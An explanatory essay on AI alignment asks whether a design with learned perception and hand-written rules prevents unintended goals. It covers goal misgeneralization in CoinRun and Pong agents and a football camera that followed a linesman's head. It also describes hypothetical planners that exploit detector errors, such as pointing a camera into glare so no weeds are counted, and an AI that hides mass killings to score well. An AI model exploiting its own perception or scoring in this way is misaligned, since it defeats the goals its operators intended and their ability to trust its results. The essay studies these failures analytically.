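# Can confining learning to perception keep an AI system's goals hand-specified?

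## Learned perception, hand-written decisions

Many machines that act on camera images split the work between a neural network and hand-written code. The network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, turns the image into a short list of named things, such as a pedestrian, an open drawer or a weed. The code then decides what to do about them, and training never changes it. Self-driving cars have traditionally worked this way, and some factory robots and farm machines do too.

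The plan appeals to people who worry about AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. If the network learns only to recognise what is in front of the machine, and people write down what the machine should do about it, an unintended goal seems to have nowhere to come from. Whether that is right depends on what exactly people write and what they leave to training. The design fits on one line:

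action = rule(perception(sensor data))

The *perception module* is learned and turns raw sensor data into *concepts*, which are named variables such as "pedestrian" or "drawer open". The *written rule* takes these concepts as input and returns an action. It can be a set of if-then statements, a task description, or a cost function, which scores possible actions so that a planner can pick the one with the lowest score. In every case, people specify the rule and training does not change it.

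### One photograph through a weeding robot

*Targeted weed management of Palmer amaranth using robotics and deep learning (YOLOv7)* (Balabantaray, Behera and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple robot that travels over rows of corn and sprays Palmer amaranth, a weed that can destroy up to 91% of a corn crop.

The robot stops, and a camera photographs the ground from above. At this point the machine holds nothing but a grid of colour values. An object detector, YOLOv7, then draws boxes on the image and gives each one a label and a confidence. The team had trained and tested the detector on 660 photographs, in which people had marked 8,462 plants as either "corn" or "palmer". Only the coordinates of the "palmer" boxes travel further. A small controller converts each of them into a movement of the nozzle along a rail:

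n = xN / W

Here x is the weed's horizontal position in the image, W is the width of the image, N is the number of motor steps needed to move the nozzle across its full span, and n is the number of steps to take. If a weed is in the middle of the image, the controller moves the nozzle halfway across. It then opens a valve, moves on to the next box, and returns the nozzle to its start after the last box. The robot rolls forward and takes another photograph.

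The only learned part of the system is the detector, which outputs boxes. The rest is one line of arithmetic and a valve. In the best of three outdoor trials, with water in the tank, the robot sprayed 24 of 37 weeds and 13 spots where no weed grew, but never the corn. The detector had learned from greenhouse pictures and the trials took place in bright sun, so the team had to accept boxes with confidence as low as 25%.

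That threshold is part of the written rule, and commercial machines let the farmer adjust it without retraining anything. John Deere (2025) reports that customers used its See & Spray system, in which cameras identify weeds and trigger single nozzles, on more than five million acres that year. On such sprayers, a lower threshold catches more weeds but uses more herbicide, as Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* explains, and a fallback mode sprays everything when the machine has problems. For weeds of the amaranth family, *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* reports that 98.0% of plants were treated at one end of the settings and 48.3% at the other.

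### Training the whole path instead

The alternative is to train a single network "end to end", from sensor input to action. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) did this at the chip maker NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their network learned to turn the pixels from a single front-facing camera into steering commands. Its only training signal was a human driver's steering angle, and it was given no labels for features such as road edges. A follow-up from the company, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), describes five layers designed to extract features and three designed to act as a controller, but notes that end-to-end training leaves no hard boundary between the two functions. The car therefore has no written steering rule that an engineer could look up.

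There are good reasons to train driving systems end to end. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that a hand-made interface throws information away. For example, a detector that passes on only a box and a label drops the rest of the scene. Engineers may also tune the perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, raises this weakness near the top.

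The worry about goals comes from a failure that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though the feedback during training was correct. One of their agents was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared the space with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still avoided every obstacle, but it kept following the new bot despite repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill and falls outside the definition. The definition depends only on which task the behaviour is good at, not on desires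 or on a goal stored somewhere in the network.

This can happen because training data rarely fit only one goal. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the bot" earned the same reward as long as the bot was an expert, just as "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" did for the game-playing agent in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). More varied training can distinguish between such goals. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents gathered apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while those trained on 100-step episodes did not. But someone had to notice that the short episodes lacked monster-free stretches, and the two-part design is supposed to work without that kind of foresight.

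### The case for writing the rule by hand

The strongest form of the argument is that training does not affect the goal. The weeding robot's training set contains labeled photographs, but no sprays, valve or reward. Two detectors that fit those photographs equally well may differ in which leaves they classify as amaranth, but they cannot encode different rules about whether to spray it, because nothing in their training was about spraying.

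People can also inspect the rule. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a proposed robot that fastens screws in a car factory. The robot may tighten a screw only if the thread matches the hole, and it must stop if the torque climbs too steeply as the screw turns. The torque must also stay below a limit that the planner looks up in a table (0.6 newton-metres for an M3 thread in a particular aluminium alloy). A production engineer can read these conditions and object to them, and software checks every plan against them before the arm moves.

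Testing is also easier. Engineers can test the weeding robot's formula without a plant or a camera, since a few dozen invented coordinates cover the rail. When something goes wrong, they can trace the fault to a module and replace it while leaving most of the others alone, which Kapse counts among the main benefits of modular driving systems.

Rewards and penalties during training offer less assurance than an explicit decision layer. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems that join neural networks to explicit logic, distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A network trained with penalties can trade a violation for some other gain, and complying on past inputs doesn't guarantee that it will comply on the next one. An explicit decision layer can refuse the action. There is also a political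 reason for hand-written rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts must supply a robot's safety rules because "the normative decision must always come from the responsible institution".

All of this is true of the rule, but the rule works on whatever the perception module outputs. In the screw example, the planner checks whether the screw and hole are compatible and gets the result "true". The hole's thread size comes from the design files and is certain. A vision model estimated the screw's, with a confidence of 0.70.

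### What people write and what training fills in

A written goal such as "Spray the Palmer amaranth" therefore consists of a *rule* (move the nozzle there and open the valve), a *vocabulary* of concepts ("palmer", "corn"), and a *grounding* for each concept. The grounding is the link between a concept's name and the things in the world that make the module report it. People write the rule and choose the vocabulary, but the grounding comes from training.

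Ye and colleagues' system, NEUPRO, keeps these parts unusually distinct. It judges from a photograph whether a robot's situation is safe. One of its rules marks a scene as unsafe if the gripper holds scissors and the scissors are close to a person. Experts wrote the rules and fixed the list of concepts, such as "holding" and "close". A network learns to give each concept a value between 0 and 1 for the objects in view. The program multiplies the values that a rule joins with "and", so 0.9 for "holding" and 0.8 for "close" give the rule a value of 0.72. Ye and colleagues state that they aim to learn the grounding and not the rules. Across seven kinds of scene, NEUPRO judged 92% of cases correctly, against 55% for the better of two general-purpose vision-language models, though the test sets were small.

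A rule can express only what its vocabulary covers. NEUPRO's rules can treat a cup held above a laptop as dangerous and a towel in the same place as harmless only because someone supplied the information that cups are hard and towels are soft. The weeding robot's vocabulary has only two terms, and neither covers a hand under the nozzle, so no change to its formula could protect the hand.

Grounding is harder to inspect because nobody wrote it down. The farmer uses "palmer" to mean a species of plant, but the detector reports "palmer" in response to some pattern of pixels that went with that label in 660 greenhouse photographs. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on why it is hard to give an AI human values, argues more generally that people care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and never about raw sense data, so a goal is only as good as the connection between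 those inferred things and the world. The essay places the conceptual difficulty in that connection rather than in the values themselves. Its argument is philosophical and concerns human minds, but it fits the sprayer well.

A written goal can then go wrong in three ways.

The rules can be wrong or incomplete even when the perception module reports correctly. If the experts forget a hazard, NEUPRO may pass a dangerous scene as safe, a limitation that Ye and colleagues acknowledge. People can find the gap by reading the rules, then write a better rule to fix it.

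In **bad grounding**, the rule is fine, but the perception module reports something false or misses something true. Examples include the 13 empty spots that were sprayed and Kapse's example of a car that misclassifies a traffic light and plans its path accordingly. These are *passive errors*, meaning that nothing in the system seeks them out.

In an **exploited error**, a planner or a training process steers towards a misperception because the written rule scores it well. Suppose the makers of the weeding robot replaced their formula with a planner and a written score that rewards having as few "palmer" boxes as possible in the next photograph. Killing weeds improves the score slowly, but pointing the camera into glare, where the detector finds nothing, improves it at once. A planner that compares enough options will find the glare. *The Pointers Problem* gives a grimmer example, in which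 an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds, optimises for the person's rankings, and settles on worlds where mass killings stay out of the news.

Any rule that sits behind a perception module can count only what the module reports, so the glare case is more than a badly written rule. The score counts boxes, while the farmer cares about plants. A cleverer score would make the trick harder to find, but it still wouldn't give the rule access to the plants themselves. The real weeding robot avoids the problem simply because its formula doesn't compare options. A robot that skilfully hunted for glare would look to an observer much like one that had learned the wrong goal.

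### Where else learning gets in

Few ambitious systems confine learning to perception as strictly as the sprayer does. A driving system has to forecast where other people will move, and engineers usually train a network for that too. Some systems also learn a *world model*, which predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions, and use it to choose between plans. Others learn the planning itself. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD, a design that keeps detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning as distinct parts but organises them all to improve the final plan. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), even driving systems that began as separate modules increasingly merge these tasks, for instance by optimising them jointly.

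Each step gives training more influence over what the machine does, even though the written rule doesn't change. For example, if a rule tells a car to yield to anyone about to cross, a learned forecast that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb can keep the car moving. Joint training goes further because it can adjust a concept's grounding to improve the plans, and the result need not match what people mean by the word.

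Learning can also change the hand-written rule. In the screw-fastening design of Wickramarachchi and colleagues, experience tunes how the planner searches and can also revise the safety table. For example, repeated cross-threading lowers the torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55 newton-metres. A specialist has to approve the change before it takes effect. Without that approval, the robot would be learning its own torque limit.

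## When a mistaken perception and a mistaken goal look the same

Covid rules kept fans out of Scottish football grounds in October 2020, so clubs in the second division sold live video of their home matches. Each ground had an unmanned unit that stitched footage from three cameras into a single feed and tracked the ball, according to Inverness Caledonian Thistle's *Today’s match against Ayr United will be available to non-season ticket holders*. The match against Ayr United took place on 24 October, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 80*, and ended 1–1. During the game the camera repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head instead of the ball. The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* reported that viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal and that the commentator apologised for the camera.

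In The Verge's *AI camera operator repeatedly confuses bald head for soccer ball* (2020), the camera's maker, Pixellot, explained that the head looked like a ball, the camera angle made it appear to be inside the pitch, and the real ball was yellow. The club's chief executive, Scot Gardiner, told The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, that there was no problem when the sun wasn't out, and that at another match the camera had followed a rat running across an electronic advertising board. According to Gizmodo's *AI Camera Mistakenly Tracks Referee’s Bald Head Instead of Soccer Ball*, the camera followed the ball most of the time. It jumped to the linesman when players or shadows hid the ball, and then went back.

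Two descriptions fit this footage. In one, the camera's rule is "follow the ball", and its detector sometimes labels a head as the ball. In the other, the detector never errs, and the rule is "follow the ball, but when it disappears, film a sunlit bald head". Either camera would have produced the same footage. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rule out unintended goals by training only the perception module, because a fault in that module can produce the same behaviour as an unintended goal.

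### Trading beliefs for utilities

In decision theory, the standard model of an agent has two parts. Its beliefs are probabilities for the possible states of the world, and its utility function scores the result of each action in each state. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's scores across the states, weighted by their probabilities.

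Suppose one agent has mistaken beliefs q and utility U, while another has correct beliefs p. Give the second agent the utility U′ = (q/p)·U. Then for every action a, summing over the states s,

Σ q(s)·U(a, s) = Σ p(s)·[q(s)/p(s)]·U(a, s) = Σ p(s)·U′(a, s)

The p's cancel, so the two agents give every action the same total and always make the same choice. This requires p to be positive wherever q is, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. If q is zero for a state that can really occur, U′ is zero there for every action. A blind spot in perception therefore has the same effect on behavior as complete indifference. The weeding robot, which has no concept of a hand, moves and sprays just like a robot whose goal gives hands no weight.

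Suppose a human operator controls the camera. A bright round blob near the touchline is either the ball or a head. Panning to it is worth 10 if it is the ball and −5 if it is a head, because viewers then lose sight of the play. Staying put is worth 0 either way. An operator with poor eyesight thinks the blob is probably the ball, while one with good eyesight would think it is probably a head.

| | Ball | Head |
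|---|---|---|
| Mistaken probability q | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correct probability p | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility of panning, U | 10 | −5 |
| Ratio q/p | 8 | 0.22 |
| Adjusted utility of panning, U′ | 80 | −1.11 |

The operator with poor eyesight values panning at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and pans. With correct beliefs and the same utility, the operator would value panning at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, and would stay put. But an operator with correct beliefs and the adjusted utility also values panning at 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × (−1.11) = 7, and pans.

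This last operator has odd tastes: they mind filming heads only slightly, but they are desperate not to miss the ball. The video clips suggest that they like filming heads, but the formula can't produce that preference, because multiplying a negative score by a positive ratio leaves it negative. An operator who did like filming heads, with correct beliefs and a score of 10 for the ball and 6.67 for a head, would also give this blob a 7. One mistaken choice is therefore compatible with several quite different goals.

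### Patterned errors and random ones

The example treats q and p as fixed numbers, but both depend on the camera's picture. The ratio q/p differs from picture to picture, so U′ needs a weight for every possible picture. In theory, an equivalent goal exists whenever the condition on p holds, but the longer it takes to state, the less likely anyone is to recognise it as a goal.

One sentence can describe a systematic error. The rule "treat a sunlit bald head near the touchline as the ball when the ball is hidden" covers most of what went wrong in Inverness, and it predicts what will happen at other sunny matches with a bald linesman.

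Random noise is different. At 25 frames a second, a 90-minute match has 135,000 frames. If a detector gets a random 1% of them wrong, the equivalent goal is a list of 1,350 frames with nothing in common, which is useless for the next match. Such a camera isn't competent at anything, so it looks broken and doesn't count as goal misgeneralization.

The Inverness camera's errors were closer to the systematic end. The pattern may have extended beyond heads, though, since an animated rat is neither bald nor round. The evidence for this is one remark by a club executive.

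### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

Economists call their version of this the problem of state-dependent utility. They had hoped to infer people's beliefs from their bets, but that fails if a prize is worth more in some circumstances than in others. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses the equality above to show how badly it fails. Suppose someone doesn't care whether a bet pays prize A if an event happens and prize B if it doesn't, or pays the reverse. They might give the event a probability of one half and value each prize the same whether or not it happens, or they might give it a probability of one third and value anything they receive in that event twice as much. They would make the same choices in both cases. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a prize has the same value in all circumstances, but Baccelli points out that no record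 of choices can confirm this.

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) builds a method on how people revise their choices after new information, such as a weather forecast. But new information is not enough for this method, which also needs people to compare whole situations, such as watching football in a stadium in the rain and watching it at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine an actual choice of this kind.

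The two operators show why information isn't enough by itself. Suppose the operator with poor eyesight and the one with adjusted utility receive the same clue about the blob. Both abandon the blob only when the clue is more than eight times as likely to come from a head as from a ball. The first starts out far too confident that the blob is the ball, and the second starts out caring far too much about the ball, by the same amount.

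An agent's choices can reveal more about its beliefs when it can influence events. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a traveller who changes their chances of survival by cancelling a flight in bad weather and going by land. Baccelli shows that when each action brings its own probabilities, the ratio q/p usually varies from action to action, so no single set of weights on the states can produce the same choices as the false beliefs. If the agent can shift the probabilities in enough independent ways, its choices fully identify its beliefs, provided that the utilities of the states don't change with the action. Baccelli concedes that choices can't confirm this assumption either. He also finds that some models outside standard expected utility theory allow beliefs to be identified even without influence.

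Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, go further and drop the assumption that the agent pursues its goal well. They describe behaviour as the output of a *planner* applied to a *reward function*. The planner contains all the agent's biases, limits and false beliefs. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

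The football camera could have a reward for filming the ball and a planner that is good at this except near bald heads. It could also have a reward for missing the ball and the same planner reversed, so that it seeks the lowest score. Or it could have no reward and a planner that simply makes these movements. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the first explanation, though most people would choose it as the simplest. Pairs with no reward, like the third, are among the simplest available, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the first. More footage wouldn't help either, because their argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. To choose between the pairs, the observer needs assumptions about the agent that can't come from watching it.

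This is a real argument for the two-part design. Its makers wrote the rule, so they don't have to infer it from behaviour, and they can compare the perception module's output ("ball, 0.8") with the picture. But that comparison is only as clear as the meaning of "ball" in the output, and philosophers have found that kind of meaning surprisingly hard to determine.

### Frogs, flies and pellets

The usual example is a frog, which snaps at passing flies but also at a small dark pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Indiana Public Media's *You Can't Eat What You Can't See* explains that a frog will starve among dead flies because its visual system picks out small moving things. We could say that the frog is after flies and mistakes the pellet for one, or equally that it is after small, dark, moving things and has correctly found one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this case against attempts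 to explain what mental states are about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the debate that followed.

The difficulty is called the *disjunction problem*. If a symbol in the mind means whatever causes it, nobody can ever apply a symbol wrongly, because each apparent mistake widens its meaning. For example, when someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat, their symbol for "cat" now means "cat or crumpled paper", so they have made no error.

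Many philosophers answer that meaning depends on what a mechanism evolved to do. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. The frog's detector spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because those things were food, so on this answer its signal could mean either. Karen Neander argues for the visible features, since a frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have evolved to respond to it. On her view, the frog that snaps at a pellet is correct, but a frog with brain damage that lunges at an experimenter's hand is still mistaken. Ruth Millikan looks instead at what the systems that use the signal needed to succeed, which suggests that the signal means food. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, reports a consensus that none of the earlier solutions is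 convincing and proposes his own.

A camera is an easier case than a frog because people built it for a purpose. Pixellot wanted its camera to follow footballs, and by that standard, following the linesman's head was an error. But the standard comes from the makers, and the machine contains no copy of it. The detector responds to some pattern that certain heads share with footballs, and an engineer could truthfully call it an excellent detector of that pattern. The written rule would then be "follow whatever has the pattern", which describes what the camera does, although nobody at Pixellot wanted that rule.

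The choice between "bad grounding" and "wrong goal" is partly a choice of words. For a machine that people made, "bad grounding" is usually the more useful description because it identifies what they need to repair, but it doesn't make the behaviour any safer.

### Telling the two apart

Engineers can still test for some differences, most directly by correcting what the system perceives. If someone overwrites the module's report so that the linesman is labelled "head", a camera with the rule "follow the ball" ignores him, while one with a rule in favour of heads keeps filming him. Changes in the weather provided a rough version of this test in Inverness. If Gardiner is right that the trouble vanished without sun, the camera ignored the linesman's head under cloud, whereas a camera built to film heads with a faultless detector would have kept following it. Pixellot told The Verge that the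 fault was a tracking problem and that it had fixed it shortly after the game. That also points to perception, though the only evidence is the company's word.

The operator with the adjusted utility would pass the simple version of the test. Told for certain that the blob is a head, this operator also stays put, since −1.11 is still worse than 0. Detecting the adjusted utility requires improving the operators' eyesight in general, then letting them judge uncertain blobs for themselves. Glasses correct the behavior of the operator with poor eyesight, but the one with the adjusted utility already sees well and keeps panning. In a modular machine, engineers can run the same test by installing a better detector and leaving the rule unchanged.

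Whether the error has a pattern also matters. Engineers can look for one by recreating the suspected conditions, in this case a bald head and low sun, and counting how often the fault returns. A patterned error deserves more concern than its average frequency suggests, because it occurs in every copy of the machine under the same conditions. Pixellot told The Verge that it had produced about 50,000 games in the previous month and that one had a tracking problem. In a statement to The Inverness Courier, the Scottish league described "a few brief instances of wandering cameras".

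The most important difference for safety is whether anything seeks out the error. How often the Inverness camera went wrong depended on the sun, the players and where the linesman happened to stand, and nothing in the camera searched for moments when his head shone.

A planner would change this, much as it would make the weeding robot hunt for glare. Suppose the camera's planner scored a point for every second in which the same detector reports a ball in the middle of the picture. The linesman's head would be easier to keep there than the ball, which moves fast and is often hidden by players, because he moves slowly and stands in the open. On a sunny day, a planner that tried out enough camera movements would settle on his head and stay there for most of the match. Unlike the real camera, this one would be competent at following heads.

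A detector's rare errors matter much more when a planner can search for them. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a ball in one out of every 10,000 views without one. If views arrive by chance, the false positives are rare and brief. If a planner can choose among a million such views, about a hundred will produce a false positive, and the planner can exploit any one of them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to errors that a planner can seek out, though it is a fair guide to those that arise by chance. Some roboticists use such a detector's reports as a training signal, which repeats this search many thousands of times and reinforces whatever it finds. If the goal refers to a learned world model, its meaning can also shift as the model learns.

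To find out which kind of error they are facing, engineers can compare how often the detector errs when the planner steers with how often it errs when a person steers through the same surroundings. A much higher error rate under the planner suggests exploitation but doesn't prove it, because a machine in closed loop can also drift by accident into places missing from its detector's training data. Repairing the detector gives stronger evidence. A passive error goes away once the detector is fixed for the conditions that caused it, but a planner that was exploiting a false positive finds another. Correct perception would still solve the problem in principle, but it would have to be correct everywhere the planner can reach, not only in the situations that arise in ordinary use.

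When a machine with learned perception and a written rule fails, an investigator can therefore ask four questions. The Inverness camera is an easy case to try them on first.

1. What did training produce, and what did people write? Training produced the ball detector. The Inverness Courier describes the camera as programmed to stay on the ball, so that part counts as written.
2. Which part failed? The detector did, when it reported a head as the ball.
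3. Would correct perception have been enough, with the rule unchanged? Almost certainly, since the camera followed the ball well whenever the detector could find it.
4. Was the error passive or exploited? It was passive, because nothing in the camera gained from filming the linesman.

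## Pong and CoinRun: what happens when decisions are learned

The Inverness camera had a written rule and a faulty detector. In two studies of video games, by contrast, training produced the decisions. Both studies use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens whatever leads to a higher reward. People write the reward, but unlike the weeding robot's formula, it shapes the agent during training, and the finished agent acts without it.

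### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. The agent receives only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many for it to rely on memorised routes. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

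The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin still had some effect on its behavior.

The agent could have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall. To find out which, the researchers looked at a second output of the network, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the actions. Across 950 images, this estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Although the network was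 trained on a correct reward, it had therefore learned two different wrong targets, the wall for its reward estimate and the right for its actions.

### Why a correct reward was not enough

The agent was correctly rewarded only for coins, but as with the agent that followed the expert bot, the intended and unintended goals produced the same reward throughout training. The agent learned to handle obstacles from the varied level layouts, but it could not learn from them which goal was intended.

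Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random placement reduced it further. Varying the goal's position worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective. Standard training maximises the average reward over all levels, so an agent that ignores the coin in a few rare levels loses little. The proposed objective is to minimise the worst *regret* in any level, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. The paper proves that an agent can still misgeneralize its goal when it approximately maximises average reward,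 but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy. The method still depends on someone having made possible levels in which the intended goal and the learned one require different behaviour.

It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects still followed a pattern. When Brown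 and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents also kept preferences from a first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal.

Pong allows a cleaner test than CoinRun, which cannot show whether correct perception would have been enough. The CoinRun agent learned to see and act together, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might not recognise a coin in a new place.

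### Pong with the correct positions supplied

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent controls one of them. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that play it in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the ball and the paddles, with their current and previous positions.
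2. Functions that people picked in advance turn this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the velocity of one of them.
3. A learned part chooses the action. It starts out as a small neural network, which reinforcement learning trains on the relations. An algorithm then converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that a person can read.

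This reverses the weeding robot's design, since people chose the vocabulary and training produced the rule. In the main experiments, the extractor read the positions from the game's memory, so it was almost never wrong.

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points. The SCoBots averaged 17.2, agents that learned from pixels 16.4, a human tester 14.6 and random play −20.7.

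When the researchers read the decision tree, they found that it compared the height of the agent's own paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle could stand in for the ball because the game's code moves it towards the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which would make the paddle the steadier signal.

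They checked this with two modified games. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to about the level of random play. This was more surprising for the pixel-based agents, because heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced their decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so their play had seemed sound.

In the other game, the "lazy" opponent stands still after returning the ball. This ought to make the game easier, if anything. A larger follow-up, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, reports scores for it:

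| Player | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO, background removed | 18 | 12 |
| PPO, objects as blank shapes | 19 | 12 |
| Non-expert humans | −15 | −12 |

The first six rows show agents trained with different methods on ordinary screen images. The performance of five of the six collapsed against the lazy opponent. The human players were poor at Pong after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, but they did no worse against the lazy opponent. Performance dropped far less for the two agents that saw only the objects than for the standard PPO agent, so the paddle shortcut isn't inevitable. However, those two agents had trained for a fifth as long, so the comparison is a little uneven.

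### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

Two descriptions fit the Pong agent, as they did the football camera. Its goal may be to stay level with the other paddle, or it may be to return the ball, using the other paddle to estimate where the ball is. Blüml and colleagues describe it the second way. On that description, the learned decision rule misperceives the ball's position even though the extractor reported it correctly. Giving a learned rule good concepts therefore does not guarantee that it will use them for what they mean.

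Pong is also a less clear case of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun. The CoinRun agent remained fully skilled but went to the wrong place. In an example from *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), a Pong agent whose opponent is hidden moves down and misses the ball, so an onlooker would probably think the agent was broken rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

Whichever description one prefers, better perception would not have helped, and results from other games point the same way. Blüml and colleagues changed the colours in some games and the course of play in others. When they painted the player's boxer red in Boxing, an agent that learned from pixels dropped from 99 points to −1, while the agent that saw objects as blank shapes stayed at 96. But when they stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, that same agent went from 33 crossings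 to none. Human players doubled theirs, from 18 to 36. Clean object information protected the agent against a change in appearance and did nothing for it when the game itself became easier. (A chicken that never gets across has lost a skill, so this is evidence of a brittle decision and not necessarily of a wrong goal.)

Delfosse and colleagues ran roughly the reverse test by training neural versions of their agents on degraded input. They made the extractor miss 5% of objects and blurred the positions by a few pixels. The agents still learned to play about as well as before in every game but one. In these games, moderate errors in perception harmed play less than a shortcut in the decision did.

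The form of perception's output does matter. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that received clean object data for 13 Atari games. With positions measured from a corner of the screen, a transformer scored 0.54 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1, worse than an agent working from pixels (0.69). With positions measured from the player's own character, the same network scored 1.10. On modified versions of the games, the transformer lost 30% of its performance when it used screen positions and 4% when it used positions relative to the character. A network that receives screen coordinates has to learn the same response again for each part of the screen.

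I would not expect this to cure the Pong failure, though, since the SCoBots' misleading cue was already a relative distance.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* argues that describing a scene as objects does not break the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball. It proposes giving agents a model of what causes what, in which the ball moves the opponent's paddle and not the other way round.

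### Deleting the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their agent by changing the set of concepts it could use. They describe a narrow edit that drops only the vertical distance between the two paddles. In the experiment, they removed the opponent from the list of objects entirely and trained new agents. These agents averaged 17.5 on normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before the change, and could also play with the opponent hidden.

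The second result is almost guaranteed, because hiding the opponent doesn't change the new agents' input. The score on normal Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is, by hitting steep shots that are hard to catch. In a game where players have to aim away from each other, removing the opponent's position from an agent's input would lower its score.

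The faulty decision could be repaired because it referred to a named quantity. Someone who knew the rules of Pong could read "distance between the paddles", see that it was odd, and remove it. A pixel-based agent with the same fault has no such entry to delete. Readability didn't prevent the fault, though, and somebody still had to look for it. Across 17 games, Blüml and colleagues found that SCoBots' performance fell less on modified versions than that of any other agent they tested, but it still fell by 20%.

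### What a written decision would have changed

The opponent in Pong follows a hand-written rule that moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. Because the rule refers to the ball itself, hiding or freezing the other paddle cannot make the opponent follow the wrong object. The agents had correct perception and still learned to follow the wrong thing. A written rule would have prevented that, so this failure supports the case for writing decisions by hand.

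The same opponent also loses to most trained agents by a wide margin. The game's makers presumably wanted the opponent to be beatable, so the margin exaggerates the disadvantage of hand-written rules, but it still shows why people train decisions.

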